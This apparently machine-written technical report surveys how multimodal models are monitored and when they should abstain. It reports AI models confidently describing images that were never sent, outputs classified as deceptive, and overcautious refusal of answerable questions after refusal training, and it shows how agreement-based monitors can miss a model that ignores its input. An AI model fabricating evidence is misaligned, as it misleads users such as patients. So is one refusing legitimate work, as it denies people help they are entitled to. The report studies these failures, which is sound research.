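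Before relying on a confidence alarm, a hospital could test whether confidence responds to the image by gradually hiding the key evidence in recent cases, as Muhamath did with a growing gray rectangle. The test requires no new diagnoses. If confidence stays level as the evidence is hidden, the alarm is unlikely to catch a real loss of image quality.

However, a model can pass such a test for the wrong reason. In Gurram's experiments, a model trained without matched control edits wrongly said that 43% of intact lesions were absent when unfamiliar software had edited the image elsewhere. It had partly learned to treat signs of editing as signs that the lesion was gone. Training with control edits reduced the error rate to between 16% and 23%.

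A good result for one finding may not carry over to another either. MedScope-4B reported few erased lesions on the main test, but it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in a separate dataset. Its first stage of training had included only four images with that condition. After retraining with more examples, it found 53 of 100 cases in new patients.

### Comparing models and watching the inputs

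Other signals can provide information that the confidence scores lack. The table shows several for the model that always answers "normal". The separate image classifier is hypothetical and correctly classifies 90% of healthy patients and 90% of ill ones.

| Signal | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement with a second copy of the model | 0% | 0% |
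| Answers that change when patients' images are swapped | 0% | 0% |
| Disagreement with a separate image classifier | 26% | 50% |

Comparing two copies of a model can mislead a monitor. Garg and colleagues tested a method that trains the same model twice with different random choices and estimates the error rate as how often the two copies disagree. If both copies ignore the image and always answer "normal", they never disagree, so the method estimates 100% accuracy at both hospitals. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise even when predictions are consistently wrong, and proposes combining a specialized model with a more broadly trained one.

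An image-only classifier is a better check because it cannot depend on the text. The rise in disagreement from 26% to 50% would justify an investigation but would not show which model was responsible, since the image classifier might also do worse at a new hospital. A hospital would also have to train and maintain the image classifier. A system that already has separate image and text branches can compare their answers with little extra work.

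A monitor can also watch the images for changes. At Hospital B, a program that tracks image features would probably detect that more X-rays look abnormal. But *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* notes that most research on detecting such shifts does not assess their effect on performance. The same alarm would go off for the model that used the X-rays correctly, even though its accuracy stayed at 90%.

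Mohammad and Younis connect a shift in the inputs to its likely effect on accuracy. They first measure a model's reliance on a cue, which is the extra error it makes when an edited image makes the cue misleading. A separate detector then estimates how often the cue misleads in the new images. Suppose the detector flags 45% of new questions, and tests show that it catches 80% of misleading questions and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The corrected share is

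$$\frac{0.45-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=0.50$$

If a model has an error rate of 8% on the original questions and a reliance of 0.30, its predicted error is 0.08 + 0.50 × 0.30, or 23%. The calculation doesn't use the model's confidence or require running the model on the new images.

In two of three photo collections, this method chose better models than selection by error on the original questions. On new images from those two, the chosen model's error rate fell from 30.4% to 18.8%. However, the detector needed 650 to 1,200 labeled examples, and someone had to identify the misleading cue first. The method also overestimated error rates, by several times on the third collection, so it is more useful for choosing between models than for estimating their accuracy.

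### Running the model again without the image

A monitor can also use the image-swapping and image-removal tests from earlier in this report. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical models, defines Image Sensitivity as the share of answers that change when each question's image is replaced with one from another case. It treats a value below 50% as a sign that the answers don't depend on the image.

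That cut-off is too strict when one answer is much more common than the other. At Hospital A, two random patients have different diagnoses only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so even a perfect model would change only 32% of its answers. A model that always answers "normal" would change none, so the test can still distinguish the two models if the monitor uses the right standard. The monitor also has to check how the measure is defined, since *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses "Image Sensitivity" for the share of answers that stay the same.

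Removing part of the image can also help to judge individual answers. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, calculate the model's entropy $H$ with the full image and again after hiding the regions that received the most attention. Their score is

$$s = H_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,(H_{\text{masked}} - H_{\text{full}})$$

where a lower score suggests a more reliable answer and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the image's effect. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. An answer whose entropy rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when the regions disappear scores 0.1. One whose entropy rises from 0.4 to 1.2 scores −0.4, so it ranks as more reliable although the model was less certain at first. The method gives it credit because the image did more to reduce the uncertainty.

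Park and colleagues tested the score on pairs of images with the same question, where one image fits common knowledge and the other contradicts it. The table gives the AUROC for separating LLaVA-1.5-7B's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Signal | Image fits common knowledge | Image contradicts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy alone | 0.832 | 0.484 |
| Effect of hiding key regions | 0.609 | 0.752 |
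| Combined score | 0.836 | 0.704 |

Entropy was no better than chance when the image contradicted common knowledge, but measuring the effect of hiding part of the image made up for much of this weakness. The method took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 0.58 for stated confidence and 7.05 for a method that samples several answers. However, it needs access to the model's probabilities and internal attention, which many commercial services don't provide. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual tokens, weighting each token's uncertainty by how much the token depends on the image.

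A model can depend heavily on an image that doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, such as a photo of a road sign with the relevant half hidden. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, gave InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, 2,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. Hiding the relevant object changed the model's confidence by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 for a random area of the same size, so the model was using the right part of the image. But the size of the change separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

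The result is weaker evidence against image removal in general. The other signals that Kim and colleagues tried did little better, with AUROCs of at most 0.54, so the model or the dataset may be part of the problem. They also kept cases in which their software found no object to hide. Confidence could not drop in those cases, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.50.

### Reading the model's internal activity

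A monitor with access to a model's internals could look for signs that the model is not using the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to do this for two open models. A "mirage" is an answer that appears to rely on an image but does not. The term comes from the MIRAGE study of models that describe images they were never given.

Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether it is a mirage, so Ben-Levi and colleagues used a proxy label. They ran the model with and without the image. If the two answers matched and the responses used similar words, they labeled the response made with the image as a mirage. If the model's response without the image was that it could not answer or was unsure, they labeled the response made with the image as not a mirage. They left out most cases in between.

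They also reworded each question four times and looked for pairs in which one wording led to a mirage and another did not. Both responses in a pair concern the same image and nearly the same question, so the probe cannot rely on which topics tend to produce mirages. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on such pairs for Qwen3-VL-32B; guessing would score 50%.

| Information used | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro (many subjects) | MedXpertQA (medicine) |
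| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words of the response | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Activity with the image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Change in activity when the image is added | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The probes that used only the run with the image did better than the response text, but on two benchmarks they were only slightly better than guessing. Probes on individual attention heads reached 81% on the radiology questions, but that figure is the best test result across every head and layer, and picking the best result favors heads that scored well by chance.

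The 96% figure is less useful to a monitor than it looks, because that probe needs a second run without the image, and the proxy label comes from comparing the same two runs. If the model's response in the second run is that it cannot see an image, its internal activity will probably reflect this. A monitor that has already done the second run can get the label by comparing the two responses, without a probe.

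The label can also be wrong, because matching answers don't prove that the model ignored the image. On yes/no questions, the two answers often match by chance. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their evidence correlational. They hypothesize that some mirages come from text alone and others from a false internal picture.

*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) describes a detector with a narrower target, words that have no counterpart in the image. It uses neurons that respond to such words, and trains on pairs of images that differ in a single element. Because the image determines whether a word has a counterpart, the examples can be labeled without guessing how the model reached its answer.

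Probes can help only when the model's internal activity contains information that its answers leave out. For the recolored objects that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied, the activity usually contained the actual color even when the model favored the typical one, so a probe could warn of the error. Gurram found almost no advantage from probing MedScope-4B. On images edited with unfamiliar software, the probes' AUROC for distinguishing erased from intact lesions was at most 0.028 higher than that of the model's own outputs. A monitor for that model would need better visual information, perhaps from a separate image classifier or a second scan.

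## Abstaining when evidence is missing or weak

A model should abstain when answering has a higher expected cost than declining. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 10, and an abstention costs 1 because a person then has to look at the case. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$. The model should therefore answer only when

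$$10(1-p) < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.9$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 1 − (penalty for abstaining / penalty for an error). If an error is penalized 100 times as heavily as abstaining, the threshold is 0.99. If it is penalized twice as heavily, the threshold is 0.5. This is selective prediction with the threshold set by these penalties instead of a target error rate.

Most benchmarks score an abstention the same as an error, which implies a confidence threshold of zero for answering. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that this rewards guessing, using an example from the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained 1% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 52%. Although o4-mini was slightly more accurate (24% against 22%), it answered 75% of the questions wrongly, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.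 With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention, the average penalty per question is about 7.5 for o4-mini and 3.1 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Abstaining on every question would reduce the average to 1, so even gpt-5-thinking-mini answered far too often under these penalties.

### When the confidence comes from the language prior

The rule works only if $p$ reflects the evidence in each case. Suppose a model's answers depend on the X-ray, but its confidence comes from the language prior and is always 0.95. With readable X-rays, it is right 95% of the time, for an average loss of 0.5. Then the scanner starts sending blank images, so the answers come from the prior too, and only 60% are right. The average loss rises to 4, but confidence stays at 0.95, so the model never abstains under the rule. Raising the threshold above 0.95 would make it abstain on readable X-rays as well.

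The rule can fail even when the prior is calibrated. If 95% of patients don't have a disease, answering "no disease" without an image is right 95% of the time, so the rule permits it. But every error is then a missed disease, which may deserve a penalty far above 10. The penalty for abstaining should also be lower when the image is missing, because the user can often send it again. If that penalty is 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.99, so a model that is 95% confident should ask for the image.

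A system therefore needs to check that the evidence has arrived before it compares any confidence with a threshold.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested whether models make this check. Its Phantom-0 test has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from radiology to painting. Each question asks about an image, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but the researchers sent no image and didn't mention that it was missing. GPT-5 judged the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some uncertainty.

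The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting anatomical detail. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

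Mirages were less common in the companies' chat products than in their developer interfaces. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that difference. Few users would type this, but software that passes images to a model may well add something like it. If an upload then failed, the model would receive the line without the image.

Models can invent alarming findings when a medical image is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, without attaching any image. The model reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal results. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which probably encouraged the model to name a disease, but a worried patient might write something similar.

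### Accuracy without images

When the same study removed the images from six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. On individual benchmarks, they kept 60% to 99%.

These percentages include correct answers that a model would get by chance. GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy without images. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 45%, which is still a lot for a test of image understanding.

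Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions. The model scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

In the most extreme test, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. This result strongly suggests that the wording of ReXVQA questions gives away many answers. It isn't evidence that the model would be useful in a clinic, because the model was trained on the benchmark's question patterns and the radiologists presumably were not.

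When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower with this notice in 23 subjects, higher in five and unchanged in two. They suggest that a model that behaves as though it has an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. That is possible, but they tested only one model this way, and an invitation to guess could simply lead to less careful reasoning. In either case, asking models to guess is an unreliable way to find out which questions need their images.

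They propose to clean a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The remaining questions are all ones that the models got wrong without the image, so the cleaned score understates what a model can do with images.

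### Training models to report a missing image

OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025 by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, but only 9% of those from its successor, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks it could not complete, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting this.

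The 9% seems hard to reconcile with the high mirage rates on Phantom-0, where the tested models included GPT-5. The CharXiv test closely resembles the training, which may explain much of the difference. Phantom-0 also covers many more kinds of image, counts any unhedged response as a mirage, and includes GPT models with reasoning switched off. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, o3 correctly abstained on 44% and gpt-5-thinking on only 53%. Training on missing inputs seems to have helped much less with other reasons to abstain.

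The problem persists in current models. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about videos without supplying the videos, and told them to answer only from the video. On 631 questions that could not be answered even with the videos, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer 5.2% of the time without the videos and 47.9% with them. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 15.8% of the time without them and 39.4% with them.

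### Taking the evidence out of answerable questions

Software can detect a missing image without any AI, but it is harder to recognize when an image lacks the necessary detail. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MM-AQA to test this, with 2,079 questions, of which 942 are unanswerable. The questions come from MMMU, a set of college exam questions with images, and MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents.

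The researchers made the unanswerable questions as follows:

1. They classified each original question by the evidence it needs, for example whether the image is essential or whether the answer requires counting.
2. They chose one of 22 changes that would destroy that evidence, such as masking a chart, corrupting the numbers in a table or rewriting the question.
3. Two vision-language models checked the result. If both could still answer, the researchers tried another change, up to five times. If the two disagreed, a person decided.
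4. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 400 items and confirmed 98% of those labeled unanswerable.

Under a standard prompt, which allowed abstention but didn't ask for it, the models correctly abstained on only 1.2% to 4.9% of the unanswerable exam questions. On documents, GPT-5 abstained on 2.0%, Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 3.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 17.0%. Models from the same families did the checking in step 3. Such models could often tell whether an item was answerable when asked directly, but they rarely abstained when asked to answer it.

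Madhusudhan and colleagues tried several ways to make models abstain more often. They asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or lower as an abstention. They also tried warning the model strongly about the consequences of wrong answers, and adding a second AI agent that could approve an answer or replace it with an abstention. The table gives the results on the exam questions, along with the average penalty per question, calculated from the published rates, if the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention.

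| Setup | Claude: right on answerable | Claude: abstained on unanswerable | Claude: cost | GPT-5: right on answerable | GPT-5: abstained on unanswerable | GPT-5: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% | 6.7 | 68.3% | 4.9% | 6.0 |
| Confidence cut-off | 57.7% | 26.6% | 5.4 | 62.8% | 39.0% | 4.3 |
| Strong warning | 59.7% | 41.7% | 4.8 | 61.8% | 37.2% | 4.6 |
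| Second agent | 38.2% | 82.9% | 2.1 | 53.6% | 61.7% | 3.5 |

Asking for confidence helped both models but lowered GPT-5's accuracy more than Claude's. The second agent increased abstention the most, but it also blocked many correct answers. For Claude, using the second agent is worthwhile on these questions if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.2 times the penalty for an abstention. At a ratio of 10 to 1, however, all eight setups have a higher penalty than abstaining on every question, which would have a penalty of 1.

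Letting the two agents exchange responses for up to three rounds worked no better than having the second agent check the first once. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B played both roles, the system with the second agent was no better than chance at separating answerable exam questions from unanswerable ones. A checker that shares the first agent's weaknesses mostly adds abstentions on the wrong questions.

A simpler method, prompting Claude to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before it answered, did better on the exam questions. Claude abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. This took one run, and accuracy was no lower than with the standard prompt. On documents, the same prompt raised abstention to 82.8% but lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 46.4%.

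### Obvious gaps and hidden ones

When Claude was given the strong warning and reasoned step by step, how often it abstained depended heavily on how the researchers had destroyed the evidence.

| Source | Change | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exams | Question asks for something the image cannot show | 78.5% |
| Exams | Question has several defensible answers | 45.8% |
| Exams | Image blurred, darkened or partly covered | 43.3% |
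| Exams | Key parts of the image masked or cropped | 26.2% |
| Documents | Evidence hidden or erased | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or tables corrupted | 71.4% |
| Documents | Question moved to a period the document doesn't cover | 64.8% |
| Documents | Note added that contradicts the document | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when a gap is explicit, such as a missing page, but try to recover an answer when damaged or contradictory evidence is still present. Contradiction was the hardest case among the documents. However, those documents still contained the original evidence, and a careful reader might reasonably trust a report over a stray note at its end. Some of Claude's answers may therefore have followed the better source. The figure is also based on only 85 questions.

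The low rate for masked exam images needs similar caution. MM-AQA scores only whether a model answers or abstains, so any answer to an unanswerable question counts as a failure, even if it matches the original answer. Yet GPT-5.1 got almost half of the MMMU-Pro questions right with no image, so a model might make a good guess from subject knowledge and what is left of a masked image.

### When a guess is legitimate

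A guess is an answer that states its uncertainty, so it should do less harm when it is wrong. Suppose a wrong guess costs 2, because the user checks it before acting, and a right guess costs 0.5 for the trouble of checking. Its expected cost is

$$0.5p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 1.5p$$

A guess has a lower expected penalty than abstaining when $p$ exceeds 0.67. A plain answer has a lower expected penalty than a guess only when $p$ exceeds 0.94. When $p$ is 0.8, the expected penalty is 2 for a plain answer, 1 for abstaining and 0.8 for a guess.

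The costs are invented, but they show why a model needs a separate response for partial evidence. The probability also has to come from something visible in the video. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, ClueProbe, around a definition that includes this condition. A question is guessable if the video doesn't show the answer but does show an object, state or action that narrows it to a few candidates and that another viewer could verify. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside some finished flooring. The clip doesn't show what happens next, but the finished part makes some answers much more likely than others.

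ClueProbe has 1,721 questions about 598 household and first-person videos. Annotators labeled 661 of the questions answerable, 429 guessable and 631 unanswerable. A separate AI model judged what each response claimed and whether it was phrased as an answer, a guess or a refusal.

With an ordinary prompt, none of the ten tested models gave a suitable guess on more than 3.3% of the guessable questions. On average, they reached the answer the clue supports on 76.8% of those questions, but they nearly always stated it as fact. They also reached it on 47.6% without the video, so a right guess is only partial evidence that a model used the clue, and a guess that names its clue is easier to check.

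A prompt that offered all three kinds of response helped some models much more than others.

| Model | Right on answerable | Suitable guess on guessable | Refused guessable | Refused unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 92.4% | 49.8% | 19.6% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.7% | 24.3% | 34.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90.8% | 21.3% | 23.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.3% | 1.6% | 51.3% | 86.8% |

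Qwen3-VL-8B looks like the safest model in the last column partly because it refused half of the questions on which a guess would have been useful. Across the ten models, those that refused more unanswerable questions also tended to refuse more guessable ones (correlation 0.83).

ClueProbe also records whether the answer is missing because something is out of frame or covered, because a detail is too small or blurred to make out, or because an event happened before or after the clip. Seven of the eight open models were least likely to refuse questions about events outside the clip. InternVL3.5-8B refused 13.6% of these but 56.0% of those about blurred or tiny details. GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B refused least often when the detail was blurred or tiny, which agrees with the MM-AQA result that degraded images lead models to answer. These three models are also the most accurate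 on the answerable questions, so they may sometimes have made out a detail that the annotators could not.

Blank inputs are a poor way to test whether a model will abstain when evidence is naturally missing or weak. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused to answer 73.0% of questions when given a blank video in place of the original, but only 40.0% of a sample of naturally unanswerable questions. A hospital that tests its system only with blank X-rays could badly overestimate how often the system will decline to interpret a real X-ray of poor quality.

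### An internal signal that doesn't reach the answer

When a model fails to abstain, it may have no internal sign that evidence is missing, or it may have one that doesn't affect the output. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, looked for such a sign using 1,404 pairs of examples, where each example is a simulated physics video with a question. In one example of each pair, the video answers the question. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the clip stops before an unpredictable motion ends, or the question makes no sense.

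Their score multiplies accuracy on the answerable videos by the difference between two abstention rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstention} - \text{false abstention})$$

A model scores zero if it always abstains or never abstains. Under a standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 16 models, at 0.292. It abstained on 49% of the unanswerable cases and 1.5% of the answerable ones. When the prompt told models to admit they didn't know if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5's abstention rate at high reasoning effort rose from 10% to 57%, and its accuracy barely changed. The instruction added no information to the videos, so the model must already have been able to detect many of the cases where evidence was insufficient.

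Pramono and colleagues then trained probes on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B to distinguish answerable from unanswerable videos. Probes trained on one type of physical scene and tested on another reached an AUROC of up to 0.91. Shifting the activity in a single layer along the direction that separated answerable from unanswerable videos made the model abstain either more or less often.

The AUROC is the best result across layers, so it is somewhat optimistic. A probe could also succeed by detecting a wall in the picture, even if the model does not represent that the wall makes the question unanswerable. The transfer between scenes and the effect of the shift make that explanation less likely for hidden outcomes. It is more plausible for unpredictable motion, where the directions were specific to each type of scene.

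Models detected nonsensical questions roughly four times as often as missing visual evidence. This comparison partly reflects the design, because some of the nonsensical questions were about things like a ball color that didn't exist. The gap was much smaller when the questions were about a detail that the video could not show.

Longer reasoning did not reliably lead models to abstain. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often with reasoning switched on. But Pramono and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt in 24% of the unsupported answers they examined, the highest rate of any model, and still gave those answers.

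### Comparing the remedies

Instructions, further training and changes to internal activity might all strengthen the signal if it exists but has too little effect on the answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) compares all three on 900 unanswerable questions. The instruction was to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on example responses, while DPO, ORPO and SimPO trained it to prefer one response over another. To change internal activity, the researchers subtracted the model's average activity before answers from its average activity before refusals, then added the difference to its activity as it responded. The table gives the share of questions refused.

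| Remedy | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Instruction before the question | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Internal change | 21.9% | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO look best, but their refusals were often unclear. Up to 30.8% of responses from the fine-tuned InternVL3-2B combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. Instructions are easy to add, but their effect depends on where they are placed. Moving the same sentence after the question lowered refusals by about 8 points for the two InternVL models and raised them by 15 for Qwen. The internal change had a small but consistent effect across different prompts.

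Refusal is also an imperfect measure of whether a model has recognized missing evidence. About a third of the 900 questions ask for subjective or philosophical judgments, which no image could settle. Suresh and colleagues checked for excessive refusal by asking each trained model to explain what was in 176 images. None refused, but the test is easy to pass because a model can describe something in any image.

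ClueProbe's training experiment used a harder one, with specific questions that the videos do answer. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 546 new questions. One version learned to refuse both guessable and unanswerable questions. For a second version, they changed only the answers to the 147 guessable questions, to the form "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue. They trained a third version on these guesses with both the ordinary prompt and the one that offers three responses. All results below use the prompt with three responses.

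| Training | Refused answerable | Suitable guess on guessable | Refused guessable | Refused unanswerable | Refused blank video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.7% | 1.6% | 51.3% | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| Refusals only | 15.7% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 99.2% | – |
| Guesses | 2.1% | 40.4% | 30.8% | 87.3% | 95.0% |
| Guesses, both prompts | 1.1% | 50.2% | 17.5% | 80.2% | 63.5% |

Training only on refusals made the model refuse too often, including on nearly one in six questions answerable from the video. Training on guesses avoided this and carried over to first-person videos, although all the training clips were third-person. It still lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 89.3% to 84.4%, mainly because the model hedged answers it should have stated plainly.

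The third version guessed best, and it was the only one to guess often under an ordinary prompt, at 37.9%. But it refused only 63.5% of blank videos and gave an answer or a guess with nothing to base it on for the rest, which the guessing score alone would not show.

Another approach trains models to use the input the question asks about. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) showed why this is needed by replacing a clip's audio with silence and asking models which sound it contained. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still named the original sound 46.6% of the time and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite 59.2%, presumably from the picture. Those answers would count as correct on an ordinary benchmark, but the right response is that there is no sound.

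Chen and colleagues' remedy, modality-aware fine-tuning, trains a model on clips whose sound and picture match and on clips whose sound comes from a different video. The model learns to answer questions about the sound or the picture from that input alone. They report better grounding on their own test and on others. However, both kinds of clip contain an answer to every question, so these examples by themselves would teach a model which input to use but not when to abstain.

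*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to decline when an image is blank or wrong for the question. It argues that ordinary training never covers such images, so a model responds as if it had filled in the image from the question. In the first stage of training, the model learns to tell the correct image for a question from incorrect ones. Across ten base models, the rate of these "mirages" on blank or wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, but the models also declined some questions about valid images.

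Developers can also check the inputs separately, without changing the model. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches the question, and withholds the answer if the match is poor. Fourteen models had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% on blank, noisy or unrelated images, and this check cut the rate to 7.5%. It needs no access to the answering model. But it probably helps little when the image is relevant but degraded, because a blurred chest X-ray still matches a question about the lungs.

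After the training in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, most of the remaining mirages involved an image of the right type, but not the one the question was about. If a clear chest X-ray belongs to another patient, the image may show no sign of the mistake, and a model that answers from it is using its evidence properly. Comparing the patient number on the file with the one on the request would catch this more reliably than any confidence threshold.

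## Abstaining when inputs contradict each other

When two inputs support different answers, a model should abstain unless something else settles the conflict, in which case abstaining wastes good evidence.

Knowing how reliable each input is can resolve a contradiction. Suppose a car's camera reads a speed-limit sign as 50, its map gives 70, and no other limit is likely. If the camera is right 98% of the time in daylight and the three-year-old map is right 80% of the time, the odds are 49 to 1 for 50 from the camera and 4 to 1 for 70 from the map. Combining them with the earlier odds calculation gives a confidence of 0.92 in 50, which is enough to answer when an error is ten times as bad as an abstention.

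The question can also determine which input to use. If a user asks what number is on the sign in a photograph, and the photograph clearly shows 50, a caption that gives 70 is irrelevant.

Sometimes two inputs conflict and nothing in either shows which is correct. Suppose a booking system has to order a scan of a patient's painful knee, but the referral note lists the left knee and the patient says in a recorded message that it is the right knee. If the two sources are equally reliable, confidence in each answer should be 0.50, and more careful reasoning about the same inputs won't raise it. This is the only one of the three cases that clearly calls for abstention.

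A system can also report the disagreement, with or without an answer. The table compares the expected penalties, again with 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention. It assumes that reading a report adds 0.2, and that the report helps the user catch half of all wrong answers and halves the penalty for reviewing the knee case because the reviewer knows what to ask.

| Conflict | Confidence | Answer only | Abstain only | Report the disagreement |
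| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and old map | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.58, with an answer |
| Clear photograph and caption | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25, with an answer |
| Note and recording | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 0.70, without an answer |

These costs are invented, but the pattern should hold quite widely. A report of a conflict is useful when the conflict leaves real doubt, and is otherwise just a distraction. Asking for another input can be better than reporting the conflict. A third independent source that is right 90% of the time would raise the confidence about the knee from 0.50 to 0.90.

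Most of the experiments below limit models to a fixed set of answers, which at most includes an option to abstain. They therefore don't measure whether a model would report that its inputs disagree if allowed to.

### Matched video, audio and text

The most controlled test of abstention under conflict is OMD-Bench, from *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) by Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez. It uses 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, thunder and a guitar, that people can recognize from video, audio or text alone. On the real recordings, people recognized them 94.5% of the time from video, 94.4% from text and 93.1% from audio, so no input gives a person much stronger evidence than the others.

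Each of the 255 questions requires general knowledge about the thing shown, such as which country developed the car. The five options are the right answer, three answers that would be right for other things, and abstaining. The researchers either keep each input or replace it with one about something else, which gives eight patterns. There is one version with real recordings and another with AI-generated video and sound, for a total of 4,080 cases.

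Human annotators decided the correct response for each case. The table compares their abstention rates with those of ten models and gives Gemini 2.5's accuracy and average confidence. All figures are for the AI-generated version with an ordinary prompt. An abstention counts as correct when the annotators also abstained.

| Inputs replaced | People abstained | Models abstained | Gemini 2.5, accuracy | Gemini 2.5, confidence |
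| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0.4–8.2% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| One | 0% | 2.5–18.2% | 91.0% | 99.3% |
| Two | 1.2% | 5.0–43.8% | 70.5% | 98.5% |
| Three | 97.6% | 14.9–81.4% | 60.0% | 96.9% |

With two inputs replaced, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its confidence fell by only about one point. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen option. Because abstaining is one of the options, high confidence can be appropriate when all three inputs are replaced, but the model chose the right response in only 60.0% of those cases.

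A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have done little here, because with an average confidence of 98.5%, at most 15% of the answers can have fallen below it. The confidence scores were more useful for ranking answers than as absolute values. The area under Gemini 2.5's risk-coverage curve was 11.5%, compared with about 20% (its overall error rate) for a random ranking. A developer with labeled examples could therefore have set a very high threshold that removed a good share of the errors.

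### Why people answer when two inputs are wrong

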